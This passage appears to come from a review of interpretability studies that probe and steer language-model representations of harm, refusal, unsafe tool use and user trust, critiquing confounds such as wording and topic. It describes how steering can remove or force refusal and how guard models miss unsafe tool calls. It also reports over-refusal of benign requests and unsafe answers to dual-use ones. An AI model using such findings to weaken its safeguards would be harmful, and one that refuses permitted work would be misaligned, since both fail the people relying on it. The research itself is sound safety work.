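| Logistic regression on | AUROC after training on AdvBench and Alpaca | AUROC after training on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, three models | 0.799 to 0.893 | 0.986 to 0.995 |
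| Words and two-word phrases | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Sequences of three to five characters | 0.567 | 0.954 |

A word count cannot detect harm itself, so if it reaches 0.955, the harmful requests must share vocabulary that their harmless partners lack. The labelling rule nearly guarantees this, because harmless requests must ask for analysis, moderation or defence, and the model that drafted them probably reused the same few verbs. A probe trained on these pairs could be detecting those verbs too.

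The activations scored higher than the text, which suggests they contribute something. But in another test, Schwarz found that adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones didn't improve the AUROC for any of the three models. Success on the other sets of pairs is also inconclusive, because those pairs follow the same rules and Schwarz doesn't report how well the word counts transfer. A deeper difficulty is that the verb also carries meaning. Whether a user wants to analyse a program or deploy it determines whether the request is harmful, so a classifier that relies on the verb is partly right. To separate a cue from the meaning it usually carries, researchers would need pairs in which "analyse" appears in the harmful request as often as in the harmless one.

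Asking the model directly gives better evidence that it can make the distinction. Schwarz showed the larger Qwen 151 pairs in both orders and asked which request would be more harmful if fulfilled. It chose correctly both times for 144 pairs, while its difference-in-means probe ranked 132 correctly. Nobody had trained the model on these pairs, so it couldn't have learned their vocabulary as a fitted classifier can. But choosing the worse of two requests is easier than judging one request alone, as a filter must.

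### Why false alarms on XSTest differ so much

Schwarz's difference-in-means probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, and the other classifiers flagged none. Wang and colleagues reported false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same prompts, with some of the same model families. The two studies chose the threshold, layer and tokens differently, and neither varied these one at a time on XSTest.

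The choice of threshold could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' support vector machine puts its boundary between the two classes. Schwarz set the threshold higher, within the range of harmful scores, so that it misses 5% of harmful prompts. Suppose Alpaca prompts score around 0, XSTest prompts around 6, and most AdvBench prompts between 8 and 12. A boundary at 4 would flag all the XSTest prompts, while a threshold of 8 would flag none of them. Under this explanation, Schwarz's matched harmless requests would score around 9.

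The studies also used different layers. Wang and colleagues took activations from the last layer. Schwarz tried every layer and kept the one that best separated AdvBench from Alpaca. That layer was between a third and three quarters of the way through the model, depending on which model it was.

Wang and colleagues used only the last token, while Schwarz took the maximum over all tokens. Schwarz adapted this method from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which compares the two choices directly. In four small chat models, they gave directions about 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean unrelated, but both directions worked. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless test prompts, a last-token direction caught 91% of the harmful ones on average. A third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, so the direction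 flagged at most about 3% of the XSTest prompts. Using the last token therefore doesn't in itself cause as many false alarms as Wang and colleagues found.

A probe can learn to rely on punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed it from every prompt. Schwarz later did the same, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. A probe that had learned this cue would classify an XSTest question partly by its final punctuation mark.

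Schwarz's own data show that the models aren't the explanation. On three of the five, Schwarz also tested a sensor that uses activations from the start of the model's reply. It flags a prompt if those activations are closer to stored harmful examples than to stored harmless ones. This sensor flagged 63% to 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, well within the range Wang and colleagues reported.

A low false-alarm rate on XSTest isn't evidence of understanding either. With the same 95% rule, the word-count classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged 4.8% of XSTest and the character-based one flagged 0.8%, but they blocked 66% and 80% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have approved the Llama probe that blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests.

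### Pairs that differ by one word

Statements are easier to match closely than requests, because adding or removing "not" can turn a harmful claim into a safe one. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) built 625 pairs this way for *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence is a weak predictor of the label. A second set of 622 pairs also includes looser matches, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields."

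Their method, PA-CCS, builds on an earlier technique called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and collect the activations. They train the probe to give the two versions scores that add up to 1, with one score close to 0. They interpret the score for "Yes" as the model's belief that the statement is true. Each pair of statements then has four scores, which can be written S₊ and S₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and H₊ and H₋ for the harmful one. Two measures summarise them:

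polar consistency = ± ½ [(S₊ − H₋)² + (S₋ − H₊)²]

contradiction index = S₊ × H₊ + S₋ × H₋

Polar consistency should be close to zero, because accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. It is negative if the model favours one statement when the suffix is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". The contradiction index is high if the model accepts both statements or rejects both. Neither measure is enough alone. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a polar consistency of zero, which looks ideal, but a contradiction index of 0.5. Both measures also look good if the model consistently accepts the harmful statements and rejects the safe ones.

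Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In those with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The median contradiction index at that accuracy was 0.41, close to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322, while switching between the two kinds of pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. They conclude that the measures respond to meaning instead of surface patterns. The control rules out a probe that only detects an extra token. But a statement with "ttt" in place of "not" is no longer the opposite of its partner, so any probe that used "not", even as a simple sentiment cue, should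 fail on it.

These pairs also confound harm with truth. The harmful statements are mostly false or at least objectionable, the safe ones are mostly true, and the technique was designed to find beliefs about truth. Adding harmless falsehoods, such as "Cats are reptiles", would help show whether the probe detects harm or truth.

### Varying intent by degrees

Many real requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, where a dual-use request could plausibly serve either purpose. To illustrate, someone might ask how to get into their own locked laptop (benign), a locked laptop (dual-use) or a laptop they stole (malicious). Each task also has four paraphrases of its dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts.

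GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts from neutral summaries of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the three versions had the intended purposes and were otherwise parallel. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets, agreed that each kept to one topic, and accepted 98% of the dual-use labels. The design also fixes the type of help requested, such as an explanation or a plan. This precaution is useful because the 20 models that Uppaal and colleagues tested were more consistently safe when asked for plans than for explanations. If malicious prompts mostly asked for plans and benign ones for explanations, differences caused by the type of help could be mistaken for effects of intent.

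Uppaal and colleagues graded the models' answers and didn't examine activations, but the sets would suit a probe study. A probe for topic should give all three versions about the same score, while a probe for harmful intent should score the dual-use version between the other two. If five phrasings of one dual-use request differed more in score than its benign and malicious versions did, the probe would be measuring wording more than intent. As with the matched pairs, though, the intent has to appear in the text, so the malicious versions may share telltale words.

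Wording affected whether the models answered safely. On average, their answers to five phrasings of the same dual-use request were all safe in 53% of sets, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. These figures are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its harm ratings for dual-use answers differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A single human rater typically differed from the others by 0.56 points.

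Uppaal and colleagues also took the dual-use requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model whether one should answer them fully, with limits, or not at all. Sometimes the model chose a full answer, which suggests that it hadn't recognised the risk. In other cases it chose limits or a refusal, even though it had answered the request without adequate limits. The balance between these two failures varied widely between models and didn't seem to be related to how often a model was unsafe overall.

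## Is the signal about harm, refusal or the kind of harm?

Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests control for topic but not for whether the model will refuse, because it usually refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. A direction computed from such pairs may therefore represent refusal instead of harm.

### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

Zhao and colleagues used exceptions to this pattern to separate harmfulness from refusal. They ran chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and sorted prompts into four groups by harmfulness and by whether the model refused. Crossed designs of this kind can also separate trust from compliance, or a test from the layout of a test. The prompts came from these sources:

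| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request |
| Harmless | XSTest | Alpaca and the rest of XSTest |

They averaged the activations of the two ordinary groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, and scored each exceptional prompt by which average it resembled more:

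s(h) = cos(h, μ of refused harmful) − cos(h, μ of answered harmless)

Here h is the prompt's activation, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A positive score means the prompt's activation is closer to the refused harmful group. If activations reflect harmfulness more than refusal, harmful prompts that the model answers should score above zero and harmless prompts that it refuses should score below zero. If they reflect refusal more, the signs should reverse.

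The average scores followed harmfulness at the last token of the instruction in all three models, and refusal at the last formatting marker. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every formatting marker after it. In the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where both exceptional groups scored as their harmfulness would predict in all three models. The markers evidently matter for refusal, because without them the models refused 59% to 85% of AdvBench prompts instead of 96% to 100%.

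The sign of the score shows which property has more influence, but the activation can still encode the other. Suppose the activation has a harm coordinate of 2 or −2 and a refusal coordinate of 1 or −1. The averages are (2, 1) for refused harmful prompts and (−2, −1) for answered harmless ones. A harmful prompt that the model answers is at (2, −1) and scores 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. This score places it in the harmful group, even though its refusal coordinate of −1 correctly indicates that the model answers.

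Averages can also hide many individual failures. Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the end of the instruction into a classifier, averaging it over layers and keeping zero as the threshold. Its accuracy on the exceptional prompts was:

| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

For Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful prompts that the model answered fell on the harmless side. The model may have answered those prompts because it didn't represent them as harmful, in which case they don't show that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately.

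The groups' different sources create another problem. The models answered almost no AdvBench prompts under the normal template, so Zhao and colleagues added Sorry-Bench. Without the markers, the models answered more AdvBench prompts, which made it easier to find answered examples for the end-of-instruction position. If many of those examples came from AdvBench, they would resemble the refused prompts in wording as well as in harmfulness. Similarly, because punctuation separates AdvBench from Alpaca, a harmless XSTest question that the models refused could fall near the harmless average because of its question mark.

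The evidence for a refusal signal at the end of the template is stronger. Source and punctuation would pull refused XSTest questions towards the harmless average there too, but these questions were closer to the harmful average. A better test of both claims would use paraphrases of one request, some refused by the model and some answered, because topic and harmfulness would stay nearly constant.

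### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. Ordinary steering didn't distinguish the two, because adding either one to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal.

The low cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2, about 0.1, doesn't prove that they represent different concepts. Llorente-Saguer compared two harm directions that also differed greatly, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 even on activations extracted with the other direction's method.

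The reply inversion test can distinguish a harm direction from a refusal direction. The prompt says what the user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In ordinary conversation, "Certainly" begins a compliant reply and "No" sounds like a refusal. A direction that makes a request seem more harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only encourages refusal should push it towards "No".

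The results for Qwen2 mostly matched these predictions. With harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question. Zhao and colleagues chose this wording because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the instruction instead.

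However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the final markers, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. The choice of tokens could therefore explain some of the difference in results. In a fairer comparison, they took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and added each one to the tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

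Topic could explain even a perfect result. In the earlier worked example, the faulty direction (1, 2.4) was mostly about weapons. Adding such a direction to a question about turning off the lights could make the model process it as a question about weapons, and "Certainly" would then be a reasonable answer. The inversion test separates harm from refusal, but not from dangerous subject matter. To test for the effect of subject matter, researchers could steer with a direction computed from harmless questions about weapons and harmless questions about other subjects. If that also produced "Certainly", the original result could be explained without a harm representation.

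Steering also needs a control for the size of the change, since a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the inversion test on newer models. The harm direction flipped 33% of answers for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a version that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

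Different directions can have the same effect on a model's behavior. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model can't perform. The cosine similarities between these directions in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Steering with any of them made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones. At that steering strength the model refuses nearly everything, so any differences between the directions' effects would be hard to see in refusal rates.

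The wording of the refusals did differ. For example, directions from questions that treat the model as human produced replies that it isn't human, while directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that directions for missing knowledge and for safety change the reason a model gives for refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a direction from refusals of harmful content changed how Gemma declined to reveal its hidden instructions, but Gemma still declined.

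A model may represent harmfulness without acting on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) therefore tests, in each of 23 languages, whether scores along a harmfulness direction separate harmful from harmless prompts and whether adding or removing the direction changes refusal. As the title indicates, the study attributes safety failures in languages with little training text to models not acting on the harmfulness they represent.

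Swapping activations between matched requests is a gentler intervention than steering because the inserted values come from a real prompt. Reblitz-Richardson swapped only the part of the activation that lay along a set of directions for moral content and measured how much of a full swap's effect remained. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 such directions reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1, moral content reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, while harm alone reproduced 59%. Refusal may therefore depend on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 and on broader moral content in Llama 3.1. However, the OLMo-3 experiment had only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related difference between judgement and refusal included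 zero.

### One harm direction or many?

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a dataset of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories. The average for the corresponding refusal direction was 0.89.

Other studies also find that models represent refusals of different harmful requests similarly. In Joad and colleagues' data, the directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.38 to 0.47 with the direction for incomplete questions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes refusal directions for harmful prompts as highly consistent across tasks.

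Topic alone could account for the variation in harmfulness directions. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared harm vector of length 1 and a topic vector of length t, and that the topic vectors are at right angles to the harm vector and to each other. The cosine similarity between two categories is then 1 ÷ (1 + t²). If t is 0.82, the similarity is 0.60, even though the harm vector is identical in every category. For the refusal directions, a t of 0.35 gives 0.89, as one would expect if topic had less influence on activations at the end of the template.

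Steering results are equally ambiguous. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the hate category's direction from hateful requests, Qwen2 answered "No" to the harm question every time. Subtracting the political campaigning direction produced a "No" for only 32% of the requests, and subtracting the average direction across categories did so for 52%. Subtracting the hate direction may remove a specific kind of harm, or it may just make the request seem less about hatred. Subtracting the adult content direction also produced a "No" every time, so the effect doesn't follow the category labels exactly.

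In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the finding that harm directions vary. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same dataset of harmful questions. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors. If the vectors were equally long, that would require an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

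The harmless prompts may explain much of this agreement. Each probe compared 10 harmful questions with 10 Alpaca prompts, so any general difference between Alpaca and the harmful dataset could affect all 55 directions. The probes' highest-scoring words in ordinary web text support this explanation. The weapons probe's included "Talal", "the" and "Halifax", and all three also scored highly for data theft. Accuracy also fell from 90% on held-out prompts from the original sources to 65% on other datasets. A nearly one-dimensional set of probes is therefore weak evidence for a single concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues' category directions also share a harmless comparison group, which may partly explain their 0.60.

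A category's direction can respond to its topic even when nobody is at risk. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes to separate social media posts about self-harm from posts with no sensitive content. On one dataset, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the model. Their false positives were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which concern self-harm but don't express the writer's own distress. The probes also missed posts that expressed self-harm figuratively.

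But some variation between categories may come from differences in the harm itself. A threat is harmful because it frightens someone, and malware because it damages computers or steals data, so a model that represents why a request is harmful should represent these differently. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic could separate this from topic effects. Researchers would subtract the model's representations of harmless requests about malware from those of harmful ones, do the same for threats, and compare the two directions. Each subtraction would cancel the topic component. If the similarity then rose from 0.60 to nearly 1, the original variation came from topic. If it stayed low, the model would seem to represent different kinds of harm, provided that noise and leftover wording differences weren't responsible.

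### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) made this kind of comparison for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. For unsafe tool use, they selected 180 pairs of records that differ only in the description of the tool the agent called; the messages and actions are identical. In one pair, the safe version labels two inputs as a username and a password, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explaining them. For harmful content, they selected 258 pairs in which both records share a scenario and tools, but the agent produced something harmful in one and nothing risky in the other.

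A difference-in-means direction ranked up to 98% of the tool-use pairs correctly in general-purpose models. When the researchers damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called, it ranked only 54% correctly, close to guessing, so the direction doesn't respond to every poorly described tool. The directions for tool use and harmful content had a cosine similarity near zero in most layers.

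Noise alone could produce a similarity near zero, because two poor estimates of the same direction may look unrelated. Jiao and Anderson therefore split each set of pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions had similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. If harmful content and unsafe tool use shared one direction, comparing them should have given a similarly high value.

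It is less certain what the directions represent. In Jiao and Anderson's printed example for harmful content, the agent refuses in the safe record and complies in the unsafe one. If many of their pairs follow this pattern, their direction again mixes harm with refusal. The tool-use direction may detect any call to an undocumented tool, whether or not the call is dangerous. Removing the description of a weather tool that the agent calls would test this, because such a call could do little harm.

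Jiao and Anderson also compared the two risks within one benchmark, to rule out differences between the datasets. They first removed the direction that separated all unsafe records from safe ones. Probes for each risk then had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk but 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Removing the direction could have produced the values below 0.5. If that direction is a difference in means, the two risks' remaining averages must lie on opposite sides of the safe average, so a probe for one risk will tend to score records of the other below safe ones. The control therefore shows that the risks differ in some way, but not that they are unrelated.

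The tool-use pairs also illustrate that models can represent information they don't act on. The verdicts of three guard models, which other systems use to screen for unsafe behaviour, ranked these pairs no better than chance. Directions in the same models' internal representations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

### Shared weights for writing harmful text

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many harms have something in common within a model. The researchers searched the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, for those that help it write harmful responses. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's prediction error on such responses, which estimates how setting the weight to zero would change the error. They then zeroed the weights that most supported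 harmful responses, except those that also mattered for Alpaca responses.

Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful output. Performance on general benchmarks changed little overall, with the largest drop in instruction following. Zeroing random weights of similar magnitude didn't have this effect. The reduction persisted when the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards, so it didn't come only from the models refusing more often.

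The weights that Orgad and colleagues identified from malware responses also helped produce hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though they had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but neither set overlapped much with the weights for answering trivia questions. The altered models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

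Orgad and colleagues say these weights are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient, since a model with only these weights wouldn't work at all. The altered models refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, so the weights may also help a model answer the kinds of request its training taught it to refuse. In base models, which haven't had that training, it was harder to reduce harmful output without damaging other abilities. Alignment training therefore seems to create at least some of the separation.

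These findings can all be true because they concern different stages of processing. A model could represent requests about hatred and malware differently while reading them, refuse both in similar ways, and use many of the same weights to write hateful text and malware. It could also represent a badly described tool in a way that never affects its verdict. Training a model to refuse a harmless subject such as cooking would help test this account. If the account is right, activations at the end of a cooking question should still resemble those of other harmless questions, while activations at the end of the template should move towards those of refused requests. If the weights needed to write recipes also began to overlap with those for malware, the shared mechanism reported by Orgad and colleagues would have more to do with subjects the model is trained to refuse than with harm.

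## Can trust be told apart from compliance?

A model may refuse a request because of its content or because of who seems to be asking. Models usually help users who seem trustworthy and refuse those who don't, so a direction computed from such conversations may represent only whether the model is about to comply.

Researchers also use the word "trust" for three things. Some study it as a concept, such as Katherine's trust in Alice in a story. Others study whether a text sounds trustworthy to its readers. Only the third group studies the model's own estimate of whether a person means well or deserves to be relied on. That estimate could affect refusals and other decisions. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) gives the example of judging a loan application.

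### Trust between two people in a story

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment with Human Trust Models* (2026), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues looked for the concept of trust in GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They used contrastive prompts, which describe a quality and its opposite, and turned the contrast into a vector in activation space. For benevolence, one prompt asks for a one-line story in which Alice kindly helps Katherine, and the other for a story in which Alice spitefully harms her. They did the same for trust and for the concepts linked to it in five theories of human trust.

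To decide which cosine similarities counted as high, they then compared 60 emotion concepts with one another and set the threshold at 0.6, which about a fifth of the pairs exceeded.

| Theory of trust | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.730 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.697 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.670 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.664 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.453 | 5 of 9 |

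Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model's representation fits Castelfranchi's theory best and Marsh's second best, but this order is fragile. Counting the concepts above the threshold favours theories that list many concepts, and McKnight's theory has the largest share of its concepts above the threshold. The averages also depend on a few low values. Without "expectation", which has a similarity of 0.22, Marsh's average would be 0.757 and his theory would come first.

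Positive tone could explain many of the high similarities. Confidence, reputation, cooperation, responsibility and competence all scored at least 0.85, and all are good qualities that people often mention together with trust. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer to score words on scales such as kind to cruel. The scores largely reduced to three dimensions, much like human ratings. If GPT-J's activations have a similar structure, almost any two admirable qualities will look related. The threshold doesn't correct for this, because the emotion concepts included opposites, and pairs of opposites have low similarities. Pairs of admirable qualities with no special connection to trust would give a fairer threshold.

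Tone doesn't explain every result, though. Benevolence had a similarity of −0.14 even though its positive prompt describes kindness. Willingness to take a risk had −0.85, even though trusting someone means accepting a risk in Mayer's theory. Debnath and colleagues infer that the model doesn't encode these two associations as the theories do. Another possible cause is wording. The two risk prompts differ only by the word "not", while the benevolence prompts describe different actions, so each vector may partly reflect how the researchers phrased the contrast. The prompts for all the concepts are about the relationship between Alice and Katherine. This shared topic should mostly cancel within each contrast, but it is far removed from whether a model trusts its user.

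### Reviews that readers trust

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) studied 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products. Readers had rated on a five-point scale how trustworthy each account seemed, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as high. They ran the accounts through chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attention block in these models is made up of parallel units called heads. The researchers recorded every head's output at the last token and trained a separate logistic regression probe on each head.

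The best head's accuracy was 66.5% for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral. Picking the best of many probes inflates such figures. Llama and Mistral each have 1,024 heads, and each probe was tested on only 280 accounts, a fifth of the data. If the two classes were equally common and the heads contained no information, the best of 1,024 independent probes would still be right about 60% of the time by luck. Real heads are not independent, so the figure from luck alone would be lower. There were also far fewer probes on the combined activations, and they did at least as well as those on single heads. The models therefore probably encode something that predicts the ratings, but only weakly.

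According to the paper's abstract, trustworthiness is most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and the writer's own accountability. The experiment trained a separate probe for each property and compared their best F1 scores. The probes for fairness, certainty and accountability did well, but that doesn't show that these properties are associated with trustworthiness, because a model could represent fairness clearly and trustworthiness faintly, in unrelated directions. F1 also depends on how common a label is. If 80% of accounts counted as fair, a classifier that called every account fair would score 0.89. A direct test of the association would apply the fairness probe to the trustworthiness labels.

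Every account describes a purchase, so the broad topic can't separate the classes, although the kind of product might. Tone is a more likely explanation, because the probes for joy also did well and readers may find happy customers more or less believable than angry ones. Length and detail could also matter, because a specific account is easier to believe than a vague one. The robustness checks used nonlinear probes and activations from other points in each layer, which wouldn't reveal whether the probes rely on these cues. Comparing accounts of similar length and tone would be more informative.

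### Refusing both users

Asking a model directly what it thinks of a user often fails. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) asked a chatbot to infer a user's gender, and the chatbot declined in 88% of conversations. The paper also trained probes to read such attributes from the chatbot's activations.

An exploratory experiment on two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, extended this approach to trustworthiness. A larger Qwen model wrote conversations in which users sought restricted information, such as medical records, or asked about technology with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Some users seemed responsible and others manipulative. In one dataset of 1,200 conversations, the assistant helps the responsible users and refuses the manipulative ones, so a probe trained on this dataset could score perfectly just by detecting compliance.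 In a second dataset of the same size, the assistant refuses both groups, although it acknowledges that the responsible users seem trustworthy. A probe trained on the second dataset has to tell the groups apart by something other than compliance.

This control is a good idea, but it probably doesn't remove compliance completely. The experimenter took activations at the last token before the assistant's reply, so the model hadn't yet read the refusal. Whatever the Qwen model had written for the assistant, the Llama models might themselves have been likely to help the responsible users, and the activations could still reflect that. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of harmfulness by sorting prompts according to what the tested model did. The experimenter could do the same here by running the Llama models on every conversation and keeping only the responsible and manipulative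 users whom they refuse.

Steering with trust directions from either dataset made the models refuse harmful requests less often. To test whether compliance explained this, the experimenter computed a compliance direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the part of each trust direction that lay along it. The remainder had about the same effect. This is limited evidence that trust and compliance are different, because subtraction removes only what the compliance direction contains. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the remainder keeps 98% of the original length, so an unchanged effect is unsurprising. Models may also have several directions that affect refusal, as Joad and colleagues found, and the remainder may contain one of them or make the request itself seem harmless.

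Another check used 90 short self-descriptions by users: 30 with good traits such as being principled, 30 with bad ones such as being deceptive, and 30 with neutral ones such as having blue eyes or being left-handed. The model had to say whether it thought the user was trustworthy. With the trust direction added, it called the neutral users trustworthy without evidence and reinterpreted the bad traits as good ones. With the direction subtracted, it became evasive rather than calling anyone untrustworthy. If the direction represented only trust, subtracting it should probably have made the model call some users untrustworthy. Adding the direction might instead make the model more agreeable, or more willing to commit to an answer. Asking "Do you think I am untrustworthy?" would help distinguish agreeableness from trust, since an agreeable model would say yes and a trusting one would say no.

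The experimenter raises similar doubts. The direction may make the model interpret every request favourably, whoever is asking. It may also represent a scientific or educational context, because the training conversations covered subjects where a professional excuse is plausible. Responsible users probably mentioned research, teaching or medicine more often than manipulative ones did. Refusing both users does not remove this difference, which lies in what the users say.

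A classifier trained on the conversations' text would show how large the problem is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple properties of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is then

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

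Suppose word counts identify 90% of the responsible users and the full text would be enough to identify all of them. A probe with 95% accuracy then recovers only half of what word counts miss. When word counts do nearly as well as the full text would allow, even a perfect probe shows little about the model. Garg re-examined four well-known studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results.

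### Helping both users

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of replies that both help the user. It defines trust as a model's willingness to rely on a claim it can't check. In one example, the assistant says that some engine bolts need a torque of 13 newton metres, and the user answers that an email from the manufacturer gives 18. The trusting reply is to use 18, while the distrustful reply is to use 18 only if the updated sheet confirms it, and otherwise 13.

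Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,000 such pairs about users' competence, good intentions and consistency. The trusting replies average 165 words and the distrustful ones 174, so length is a poor cue for telling them apart. Lasnier and colleagues checked 60 pairs by hand and agreed with the label on which reply was trusting in 88% of them.

They trained one steering vector per layer instead of subtracting averages. Adding the vectors should make trusting replies more likely, and subtracting them should make distrustful replies more likely. This worked on new conversations in all six models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

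In three of the models, the researchers compared the trust vectors with a refusal direction and a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The average cosine similarities were all within 0.02 of zero. But as with directions for harm and refusal, a low similarity doesn't prove that the vectors represent different things. Lasnier and colleagues used the same conversations to train one set of trust vectors for the user's message and another for the assistant's reply. Both sets changed how much the models trusted users, yet the similarities between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.17.

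The behavioural comparison is also imperfect. Sycophancy steering changed most safety test scores by less than 5 percentage points, far less than trust steering did, but the researchers added the sycophancy and refusal directions at a single layer and the trust vectors at every layer. Refusal steering disrupted the models too much for a useful comparison. It reduced a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ordinary tasks from 68.6% to 27.4% or 4.8%, depending on the sign of the steering.

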